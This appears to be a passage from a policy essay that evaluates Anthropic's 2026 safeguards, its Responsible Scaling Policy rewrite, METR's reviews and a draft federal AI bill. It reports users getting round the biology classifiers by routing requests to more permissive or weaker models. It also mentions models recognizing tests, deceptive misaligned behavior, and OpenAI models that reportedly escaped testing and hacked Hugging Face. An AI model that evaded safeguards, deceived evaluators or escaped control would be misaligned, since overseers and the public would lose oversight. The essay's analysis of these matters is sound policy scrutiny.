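A company can get such a reduction by loosening the threshold, which lets more malicious requests through, or by building a classifier that better distinguishes malicious requests from legitimate ones, which doesn't have to. Anthropic says it did the second. It checked that the new classifier would still "generally" block harmful requests and dual-use research, which could serve good or bad ends. But the announcement didn't include the share of harmful requests missed before and after the change, so readers can't tell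 whether more now get through.

### Whether the models help people make weapons

The case for a strict filter depends on the models being useful to someone who wants a biological weapon. Anthropic tests this with uplift trials, which compare people who have an AI model with people who don't. In a 2025 trial, participants spent up to two days writing a plan for acquiring such a weapon. Those who could use Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic (2025) released the model with stronger protections aimed narrowly at certain weapons-related tasks.

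Making a weapon takes laboratory skill, materials and luck as well as a plan, and a trial of written plans can't measure how much a model helps with those other things. Anthropic also says that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a *sophisticated* user, but it can no longer give that assurance for its recent models. In August it said that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks and could give a malicious person "significant uplift", meaning abilities they couldn't find anywhere else.

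The announcement gave no figures for that conclusion. In his October post, Amodei similarly mentioned "concerning results in bio uplift trials" as a reason for the safeguards. The general trend has some outside support. In *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, the biosecurity group SecureBio found that successive models improved on benchmarks relevant to biological risk, from troubleshooting laboratory work to writing code for lab machines. It is harder to determine whether that improvement amounts to significant uplift, and Anthropic has relied mostly on its own tests to do so.

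Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons. The September threat report describes five cases, in which the classifiers blocked much less of the work than his summary suggests.

In the first, from May 2026, a classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application to alter the chikungunya virus in ways that could make it spread more easily and evade immunity. The application presented the research as civilian, but the work was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic traced the requests to a platform that let dozens of researchers in unsupported regions use Claude covertly, and it banned the accounts. The operator returned within days and set up the platform to send sensitive requests to more permissive models, with Claude writing much of the code.

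In the second case, a researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The classifiers blocked this work on the stronger models, so the researcher used two of Anthropic's weakest. Anthropic thinks these models provided mainly clerical help.

The other three projects went ahead largely unhindered. In one, Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The other two involved toxins that could lead to either medicines or weapons. Anthropic designed the classifier mainly to stop novices from learning how to make known weapons, and the company says the classifier let these two projects through "by design".

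Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists meant harm. It withheld their names and countries partly because it was uncertain about their aims, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The word "potential" in Amodei's sentence is therefore important. The cases show that people doing worrying research want American models badly enough to hide who they are, but not that Anthropic stopped a weapon. They also give reason to doubt that a filter could stop a trained scientist with a plausible project.

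### The complaints of biologists

Constantin reported Amodei's remark that biologists joke about how strict Anthropic's safeguards are. Some biologists have serious objections. In June, a practicing biologist writing anonymously accused Anthropic of fearmongering and of publishing poor research that could lead to restrictions on legitimate work. According to *Anthropic, Please Don't Ruin Bio* (2026), the biologist argued that all technology can be used for good or bad, so Anthropic has to show that biology combined with AI has an unusually bad balance of harm to benefit. The biologist also said that Amodei had asked for government regulation and got export controls on his own models, and warned that the same approach to biology would block legitimate questions.

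The demand for evidence is fair, and Anthropic could do more to meet it by publishing detailed results. But the worst outcome in biology is much worse than in most fields, because a pathogen can spread far beyond where someone releases it. A company that expects such a risk can reasonably act before the evidence is conclusive.

The August update helped patients, students and doctors more than researchers. Fable 5 still sends questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, and Anthropic admitted that this makes Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. According to *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab* (Deutscher, 2026), the company opened its own biology lab in September. If its scientists can use models that it withholds from others, Anthropic has an advantage over the biologists it restricts. That is a good reason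 to want someone outside the company to check what it restricts, though it doesn't prove a bad motive.

### Access for vetted researchers

In response to the biologists, Anthropic offers the Life Sciences Verification Program, which lets life science professionals apply to use Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biology. Security teams can apply to a similar program for hacking tools. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days to look for misuse.

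Vetting adds information that a classifier doesn't have. The same question about a toxin is less worrying from a known pharmaceutical company than from an account opened this morning with a random email address. In the invented example, if vetted researchers had sent half of the 500,000 blocked requests, Anthropic could answer another 250,000 questions without loosening the filter for anyone else. According to the threat report, trusted-user programs are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities.

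OpenAI has reached a similar view. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* serves selected institutions that have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers. But such programs favor large, well-known institutions. A student, a small company or a scientist in an unsupported country may have an equally good project but no way to prove it.

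Vetting can also fail when the people being checked are honest. Anthropic itself noted that the Soviet bioweapons program Biopreparat employed thousands of scientists, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research. They might have passed a check of their credentials and intentions without lying.

### Whether a private company should decide

These programs give Anthropic a great deal of power, because it decides which security teams can test their software with the best tools and which biologists can use the best model. People it turns down have no public body to appeal to. Z.ai raised a similar objection when it released GLM-5.3. According to Baptista and Chen, it argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced tools for cyber defense, and that a few companies with closed models shouldn't control those tools. Z.ai was promoting its own product,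 but small teams do defend a lot of important software.

Amodei accepts part of the objection. In his October post he called "strong antibodies against corporate power" a healthy feature of a free society, especially when the issues are this grave. He argues more broadly that governments should set the rules, and he has asked for laws that would bind Anthropic too. Until such laws exist, private companies decide who gets access, even when they release a dangerous model to everyone. A company can later lift a restriction, but it can't take back a model's weights once it has published them.

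That is a good reason for Anthropic to make the decision, but not to make it alone. Anthropic could publish the criteria for its programs, report how many applicants it rejects and why, and let independent experts hear appeals. These steps wouldn't require an act of Congress and would reveal little that a malicious applicant could use.

### Misuse and loss of control

Both decisions address misuse but do very little about loss of control, which is their most serious limitation. Anthropic reported that an automated assessment of Mythos 5 found a low level of misaligned behavior, including deception and cooperation with misuse. It expected a similar level in Fable 5 because the two are the same underlying model. The filters that made Fable 5 safe enough to sell changed what users could get from it but not the model's own tendencies. A model could also cause trouble while its developer uses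 it internally, before any customer has access to it.

For critics who worry mainly about loss of control, the two decisions address a different problem well. Project Glasswing still offers some protection against both dangers. Once Mozilla has fixed a flaw, neither a criminal nor an AI system that has escaped its developer's control can exploit it. Such fixes limit the damage an escaped system could do, but they do nothing to stop it from escaping.

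## The safety policy Anthropic rewrote

Anthropic decided to delay Mythos after it had seen what the model could do. It wrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) to settle some decisions of that kind before it had a finished product and a launch date. Calvin's fifth item is that version 3 of the policy, published in February 2026, dropped the promise to slow down or stop when safeguards fall short. His sixth is that Anthropic wrote a second, weaker document alongside it.

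### What a revisable promise is worth

Someone who tells a friend "I'm planning to help you move on Saturday" has stated an intention, and can change it with little more than an apology. A promise would give the friend a reason not to hire movers, and a right to complain if nobody turns up. A published plan falls between the two, because its author hasn't promised anything but readers can compare the plan with what happens and ask about the difference.

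A company can usually rewrite its promises about its own conduct. At Anthropic, the board has to approve any change to the safety policy, and the company has to publish the new text by the day it takes effect, with a record of what changed. Anthropic had therefore at least promised to keep each rule or withdraw it in public, so some critics go too far when they conclude that it never committed itself to anything. Withdrawing a rule in public damages a company's reputation, but this protects people only if withdrawing the rule would hurt the company more than obeying it. Obeying a rule to stop could cost a frontier company billions of dollars.

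### The policy of 2023

When Anthropic wrote the first version of the policy in September 2023, language models did little more than chat, and the company was making rules for dangers that didn't exist yet. The policy used if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of ability, such as knowing enough biology to help someone make a weapon, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above largely blank, hoping to fill them in once it knew more.

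Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the original policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The commitment covered training as well as sales, so Anthropic might have had to wait to build a model until the safeguards were ready.

The mechanism worked at least once. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, and it credits the policy with pushing it to develop the classifiers that now screen biology questions. But it also changed the rules as it approached them. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new level by the time it reached the level below. In May, the same month it activated ASL-3, it decided that the ASL-3 security standard need not protect against sophisticated insiders, because a biological attacker was more likely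 to get around a model's safeguards than to steal the model. That reason is sensible, but a company about to miss its own standard would also have had a motive to relax it.

### What version 3 changed

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite in the post announcing it. The first was that the thresholds turned out to be unclear. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

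The second reason was that governments had done little. Anthropic had hoped each threshold would prompt other companies and lawmakers to act too, but this hadn't happened at the federal level. The third reason was that one company might be unable to build the safeguards the higher levels would need. The research institute RAND describes a security standard, SL5, that could stop the most capable states from stealing a model, and says meeting it is "currently not possible".

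Anthropic could have avoided the problem by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it would always comply. It said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. That counts in the company's favor, because quietly weakening the policy would have drawn much less criticism than openly backing away from it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on February 24. Its four thresholds concern known chemical and biological weapons, new chemical and biological weapons, AI systems in a position to commit sabotage, and AI that automates research. For each threshold, Anthropic set out its own plans separately from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic says it can't commit on its own to following the industry-wide recommendations.

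The gap between Anthropic's recommendations and its own plan is widest for automated research. Anthropic recommends that a developer have security close to RAND's SL4, one level below the standard that nobody can yet meet. It also recommends controls that limit every employee's ability to get around the rules on using the models, "up to and including the company's CEO". Its own plan is to do ambitious security research, keep a central log of all important AI development, test Claude's behavior systematically, develop better attacks on its own safeguards, and publish reports. These steps are useful, but a company could take all of them and still be unable to prove that its model is safe.

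Anthropic still firmly commits to keeping or improving its ASL-3 protections, publishing a risk report every three to six months, and not using contracts to stop employees from raising safety concerns in public. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists other aims, which it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met one of them almost three months early. The goal was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would do at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty program combined. This goal was specific and had a deadline, but Anthropic itself made the judgment, on October 6, that it had been met.

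None of the four thresholds is about helping users hack, so the new policy did not require Anthropic's best-known act of restraint, the delay of Mythos. Amodei could cite this as proof that the company holds back without being forced to, but it also suggests that the policy governs fewer important decisions than its length implies.

### The revisions since February

Anthropic has revised the policy four more times, most recently on July 8, in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Some of the changes made it stricter. In April the company gave new powers to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect members of its board. The trust can now demand an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers. Since July, Anthropic has also had to disclose each redaction in the public version of a report. Another July change reduced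 openness inside the company. All staff with regular clearance used to be entitled to see the unredacted report, but now Anthropic has to show it to at least 200 employees.

The threshold for automated research has changed most. In February, a model met the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Under version 3.4, the threshold is met if a model can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause.

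Doubling the pace of progress is a high bar because yearly gains multiply. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of methods each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. A year at double speed would have to produce two years' worth of progress, an 81-fold gain. Doubling every researcher's productivity would probably not be enough.

In July, Anthropic also decided how the threshold applies when AI speeds up research but something else slows it down. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress, but AI's help keeps it at its old speed. AI has doubled the pace compared with what would have happened without it, but the threshold isn't met because the overall pace hasn't risen. Anthropic argues that the threshold should catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and that steady progress is not a sign of it. I find no fault with the logic as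 far as it goes, but the change makes the threshold harder to reach, and it came only a week before July 15, the date of the models Anthropic assessed in its next risk report.

### One case under both texts

Suppose Anthropic has a model that crosses the threshold for automated research, but its safeguards aren't ready and a rival released a similar model last month.

Under the old policy, Anthropic couldn't release its model until the safeguards were in place, and might have had to stop training it. The rival's release didn't change that by itself, but Anthropic had warned in older versions of the policy that it might revise key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. It could therefore either wait or publicly rewrite the policy.

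Under the new policy, the answer depends on the rivals. In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic promises to try to match any rival's better safeguard that it could adopt at a similar cost, though not necessarily to delay a model for it. For models that cross this threshold, the appendix also sets out when Anthropic has promised to delay:

| Situation | What Anthropic has promised |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | Delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until its lead is gone |
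| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that case | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
| Neither of these | No promised delay |

In the example, the first row doesn't apply because the rival had such a model first. If the rival and everyone else with such a model were careful, Anthropic has to match their safeguards before it releases its own model. If any one of them was careless, Anthropic is no longer bound by the promise and may go ahead, even if four others have excellent safeguards.

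Anthropic intended this result, arguing that if one developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. But the policy therefore requires the least of Anthropic when other developers are behaving worst. The condition in the first row is also hard to meet, because a company rarely has clear evidence of what its rivals are building in secret.

Anthropic would still have other duties if it went ahead. If its case depended on rivals already posing the same risk, the board and the trust would both have to approve the decision. Anthropic would have to publish its comparison with competitors, say what it had done to warn the public and press for regulation, and admit it if the risk was high in absolute terms. Since April the policy has also said that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing even when the appendix doesn't require it. This is a stated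 intention, whereas the old policy committed the company to wait.

The change matters less for known biological weapons, because Anthropic has promised to maintain its existing protections against them, including its classifiers, whatever its competitors do.

### The Frontier Compliance Framework

Several governments now require frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic meets these requirements partly through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and keeps the RSP for the risks it considers most important. Calvin says Anthropic was the first company to create a weaker document of this kind, and that nothing in it is binding on models used only inside the company.

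If Calvin is right, the omission of internal use is serious. Months before any customer sees a model, a company can use it to write code, run experiments and help train its successor. Most of the danger from automated research and much of the danger from sabotage arise during this internal use.

The RSP does cover some of this. Anthropic must include an internal model in its risk reports if the model's risks significantly exceed those already covered, or if Anthropic uses the model for large-scale, fully autonomous research. When Anthropic finds that an internal model poses much greater risks, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, discusses Mythos 5 and a model identified only as "Model 2", and describes a review that takes place before Anthropic uses a model internally.

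Calvin objects mainly to which document contains Anthropic's commitments, and less to what the company does. The RSP is voluntary, so if the promises about internal models appear only there, Anthropic can revise them as it revised the others, while the document it wrote for regulators commits it to less. A company has an obvious incentive to promise less in a document that a government may enforce.

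In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei answered that the framework was necessary for flexibility. That explains why a company might want a weaker document, but it doesn't rebut the claim that this one is weaker. The details of the charge, including the claim that no other company did it first, are based on Calvin's reading.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, described the main change as Anthropic no longer committing to hold back potentially unsafe models "if someone else did it first". In a second post, on the details, Mowshowitz wrote that nothing in the new version is a commitment. That is an exaggeration, since Anthropic makes promises about risk reports and existing safeguards, but the reason behind it is good. Anthropic can change the contents at any time and relies on "strong arguments" instead of fixed rules, so Mowshowitz concluded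 that the policy's central principle is trust.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organization GovAI, gave a more mixed verdict. GovAI first reacted rather negatively, mainly because losing the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. It became more positive after a closer look, because Anthropic wasn't lowering any existing safeguard. GovAI also thought the roadmap and the risk reports would make the company more transparent, although both still rely largely on Anthropic's own account of itself.

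One defender of the rewrite, in the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, conceded more than Amodei has, saying that policies like the RSP had always depended on governments turning them into regulation. Because that had become extremely unlikely, the defender argued, Anthropic was right to aim for transparency instead. This was a fair reading of Washington in February, but it looks weaker now that members of Congress have proposed frontier AI laws and Amodei is asking for legal speed limits. Anyone who accepts the defender's argument for giving up the old commitments now has a reason to reconsider some of them.

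Anthropic kept its promise to change the policy openly, and there is no public evidence that it released a model in violation of the rules in force at the time. Its promise to halt had not yet forced it to stop when it withdrew that promise, but people may have relied on it in the meantime. Amodei says that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and a public commitment to halt would have been an obvious one. Anyone who relied on that commitment has a legitimate complaint, even though Anthropic gave notice.

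Anthropic first had a Mythos-class model in the same month as the rewrite, so the timing also looks suspicious. But the rewrite's main author had already been pushing for it for about a year, so Mythos can't have been the original reason.

The best evidence for Amodei came later. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on November 30 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The company acted alone, nine months after giving up its promise to stop unilaterally, which makes it harder to argue that it rewrote the policy because it never meant to hold back. But a pause on general release doesn't stop a company from using new models internally, and Anthropic can end it at any time.

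### What the outside reviewers found

Anthropic has replaced the old commitment with transparency, mainly through risk reports, and outside review. The August report's argument about misaligned models has eight numbered claims, including that the models probably don't have strong hidden abilities, that the misbehavior Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm, and that severe misbehavior it doesn't know about is very unlikely. The report also lists ways the argument could fail, such as models recognizing tests more often than Anthropic believes. This format is an improvement on a bare assurance because readers can challenge each claim separately.

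The policy requires an outside review whenever the trust asks for one. Otherwise it requires one only if a report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and Anthropic has redacted so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. Anthropic decides whether both conditions hold. In August, it hadn't declared the threshold crossed, but it let the evaluator METR review parts of the report. Unless the trust had asked for this, Anthropic did more than the policy required.

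The first of these reviews, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), appeared on October 20, the day before Amodei's post. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. The full review described in the RSP gives reviewers much more freedom, because they may publish anything that isn't confidential.

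METR had much better access for its next two publications, both released on November 5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But it considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, its central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and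 suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public statement accurately summarized Anthropic's best guess but left out the uncertainty. That uncertainty mattered because a factor of two was the line at issue, and because the company's obligations grow when it decides that a model has crossed the automated research threshold. Outside review worked as Anthropic said it would. Reviewers with no financial stake in the answer read the private evidence, disagreed with the company in public, and gave readers a better idea of how close the call was.

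Readers still can't check the call themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its overall conclusions about risk and publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That is a better justification than most, since Amodei says he fears faster progress everywhere, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead. Full disclosure would not have settled everything either. METR reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to put it together.

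### METR inside the company

Anthropic announced the more ambitious arrangement, employee-like access for six METR staff, on October 15. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six have company equipment, a workspace in Anthropic's offices and access to its internal tools. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Anthropic can't veto the evaluators' reports, though it can require redactions of some sensitive findings. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

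Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter to a good evaluation as well as access, EconoTimes reported. Six people also have a lot to monitor at a company whose models write much of its code.

A month before the announcement, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR isn't independent enough, has too few staff, and has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a shared research center that also hosts some of them. Gyges pointed out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

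Anthropic has adopted much of that standard in its written policy. For a full review under the RSP, the reviewers and their superiors may not have a financial interest in the company, or a family member, partner or housemate who works there. Ordinary friendships and the prospect of a job at Anthropic are harder to rule out in such a small field. The November reviews are some evidence that METR will contradict Anthropic despite these ties, though both agreed that the immediate danger was low. It would be harder for METR to conclude that a valuable new model was too dangerous to use.

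Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. A bank supervisor works for a government that can fine or close the bank, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation. METR can say publicly that it thinks a model has crossed a threshold, but under the RSP, Amodei and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead.

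## The laws Anthropic backed and the bill it drafted

Only a law can give outside evaluators authority that a company can't take away, so Anthropic's record on legislation matters more than most of its voluntary promises. Amodei listed that record first, writing that Anthropic played "a key role" in SB 53, California's AI safety law, and in other state laws when supporting them was politically dangerous. Calvin's last item is the draft federal bill that Politico published on October 16, 2026, which would have overridden SB 53.

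A company can support a state law as a stopgap and later prefer a national one without contradicting itself. Calvin objects that the draft's federal rules were too weak to justify replacing the state laws.

### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which is mainly a transparency law, on September 29, 2025. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), it requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. The heaviest duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They normally have 15 days to report a critical incident, and California can fine them up to $1 million per violation.

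The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Companies have to explain how they assess and reduce such risks, and then do what they said. But the law doesn't set a safety standard that a model must meet before release, require an outside audit, or let the state stop a release.

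### Whether Anthropic wanted a stronger law

Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 and was "not the limiting factor" in how strong the final law was. Some public evidence supports this. Anthropic endorsed the bill on September 8, 2025, five days before the legislature passed it, while OpenAI opposed it. In its endorsement, Anthropic said that developers should have to give more detail about their tests, that the computing threshold might miss some powerful models, and that regulators should be able to update the rules.

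But those were suggestions for later, and Anthropic made them when negotiations were nearly over. In July, the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, had announced amendments that expanded it into a transparency law for the largest AI companies (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that tech industry lobbying later weakened the bill, at the expense of safety and liability provisions. He also reported, in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), that late amendments narrowed the group of employees the law protects.

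Amodei's claim is plausible because most companies in "the tech industry" had a clearer interest in a weak law than Anthropic did. A bill's most determined opponents usually do the most to limit it, and Anthropic wasn't one of them. But Amodei didn't say which provisions Anthropic had asked for. Confirming what the company said in private would require its letters to legislators or an account from someone who negotiated with it.

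Critics have a better case on earlier bills. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them, hire outside auditors every year, and be able to shut them down promptly. Anthropic declined to support the original version. It asked legislators to drop penalties that could apply before a model had done any harm, and they adopted several of its proposals. Amodei then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it, and some of the bill's supporters still blame Anthropic for weakening it.

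Amodei now also lists New York's RAISE Act among the laws Anthropic helped to pass, but in June 2025 co-founder Jack Clark worried publicly that it was too broad and might hurt smaller companies. Andrew Gounardes, its state senate sponsor, replied that he had written it to exclude them.

In both states, Anthropic had doubts about a bill before it supported a version of it. Its support was probably still valuable, since legislators find it easier to regulate an industry when a leading company says it can live with the rules. Supporting the bills also took some nerve, because President Trump wanted Congress to override state AI laws. But the phrase "argued for a stronger version" is accurate for only one bill, so it would be a misleading summary of the whole record.

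OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, has since changed its mind about SB 53. In August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI's own models had just escaped from testing and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, which explains the timing much better than a race to the top led by Anthropic's example.

### What Amodei asked for in June

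By June 2026 Amodei thought transparency was no longer enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explained that Anthropic had favored transparency in 2025 because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, and a law written too early might have regulated the wrong things. He cited the company's own safety policy as an example. When a list of requirements is fixed, he wrote, the ones that turn out to matter very little can easily take up 95% of the work, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list. He gave the same reason for his mixed feelings about SB 1047.

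Because of Mythos, he believed the risks were now clear enough to justify binding rules. The essay's first proposal is to regulate AI models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates airplanes. An outside body would test every model above a certain level of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. Companies would also have to protect their models from theft and report safety incidents promptly.

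Amodei added that the blocking power needed protections against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. He also thought AI might soon become less like airplanes and more like nuclear material, and that governments would then need stronger measures.

Anthropic published a legislative proposal with Amodei's essay. It also asked Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to a Reuters report, Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*. When the draft bill leaked in October, a company spokesperson said it represented the June proposals, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). But the draft is weaker than the essay on several points.

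| | Amodei's June essay | The October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | A government agency, or private evaluators that the government authorizes and inspects | Private evaluators that register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
| Who can block a model | The government, in light of an outside assessment | A federal court, if Commerce persuades it |
| Dangers that justify blocking | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, automated research | The first three, if the harm is imminent and large enough |

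The largest difference is the burden of proof. An airplane's manufacturer has to satisfy the regulator that the plane is safe before it can carry passengers. Under the draft, a model can stay on the market unless the government proves that it is dangerous.

### The state laws it would override

Stanciuc reported that the draft would override state rules for frontier AI on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Hashim named three laws it would displace: SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Amodei credited Anthropic with helping to pass these same three laws. States could still enforce their child safety and civil rights laws, and people could still sue under state law if an AI system harmed them.

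The main rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, did much the same. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it on July 23 with five original cosponsors, including Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to its sponsors' summary, reported in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would replace a patchwork of state rules with national standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reporting and risk assessment. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, had considered an earlier version the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought its preemption was so sweeping that passing it unchanged would do more harm than good.

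So Anthropic did not introduce preemption into the debate. But its draft went further than FRONTIER in one respect, by preventing state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that a court order against a dangerous model would probably be harder to get under the draft than under existing law.

Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered that the company had said since 2024 that Congress should override state AI safety laws only with a very strong federal standard. He wrote that preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like", and cited nuclear safety as a field where federal law already overrides state law. He added that some members of Congress have deep reservations about passing an AI law that doesn't limit regulation by either the states or the federal government. Mowshowitz thought this reply was better than defending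 the draft as written, but still unacceptable, because the draft was not a very strong federal standard.

Preemption is also the part that Anthropic most clearly promised to rewrite. Cimino called the wording "not precise enough" and said a new version would clarify that states keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's *capacity* to shut down a model. That falls short of what Calvin wanted, because a state could require every company to be able to shut down its models and still have no power to order a shutdown.

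California was already considering stronger rules. On September 18 Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory independent checks, auditors placed inside companies, and kill switches, Moses reported. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how California is putting SB 53 into practice, Ziosi (2026) argued that the state's choices would affect AI governance well beyond its borders. A federal law like Anthropic's draft would have taken many of those choices away from California.

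### What the government would have to prove

According to Hashim, the draft would require the Commerce Department to petition a federal court to stop a model, with a detailed case separate from anything an evaluator had found. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. It would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Calvin noted that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

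Suppose an evaluator finishes testing a model on Monday and decides that it could soon help someone release a pathogen. The draft gives the evaluator 72 hours, until Thursday, to tell Commerce. Commerce then has to build its own case about a model its staff may never have examined, and a judge considers that case from scratch. Unless the company voluntarily withdraws the model, people can keep using it until the judge rules.

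The risk would also have to be imminent, which is hard to show with AI. A model that could teach thousands of people to make a biological weapon is dangerous from the day of its release, even if nobody can identify anyone who is about to make one. By the time the government could detect an attack in progress, blocking the model might no longer help.

Cimino said Anthropic wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over dangerous workplaces or chemicals. He acknowledged that the bar for halting a model couldn't be so high that the government never used the power when it was needed. But he called that power substantial and wanted to guard against its abuse.

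Mowshowitz rejected the comparison, arguing that workplace dangers are ordinary while a mistake with frontier AI could be permanent. He also pointed out that workplace law is faster than Cimino's example suggests, because the government can get a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He thought the government should be able to take a model down at once, and that the company should then have a quick way to challenge the decision in court.

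Anthropic has reason to fear government abuse. In February the administration ordered agencies to stop working with the company, and in June it forced Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 on what Anthropic said was only verbal evidence. A court that demanded proof might have prevented the shutdown. Hashim thought the draft bill was clearly written by a company trying to protect itself from a capricious government.

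But it is unclear whether the draft would have helped. The June order was an export control directive, and Cimino said the bill would leave export controls and other national security powers alone. If he is right, the government could issue another such order. Stanciuc, however, reported that the draft bars every other agency and official from suspending a model, which appears to remove powers that Cimino said the bill would preserve.

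Mowshowitz's proposal handles both problems better. A wrongful order would still be expensive for the company but, unlike an epidemic, could be reversed by a court within days.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

The draft and FRONTIER both require outside evaluations. Under the draft, evaluators would register with Commerce but wouldn't need a license or have to meet any federal standard. AI companies could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Hashim reported that Bullock expected auditors to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price.

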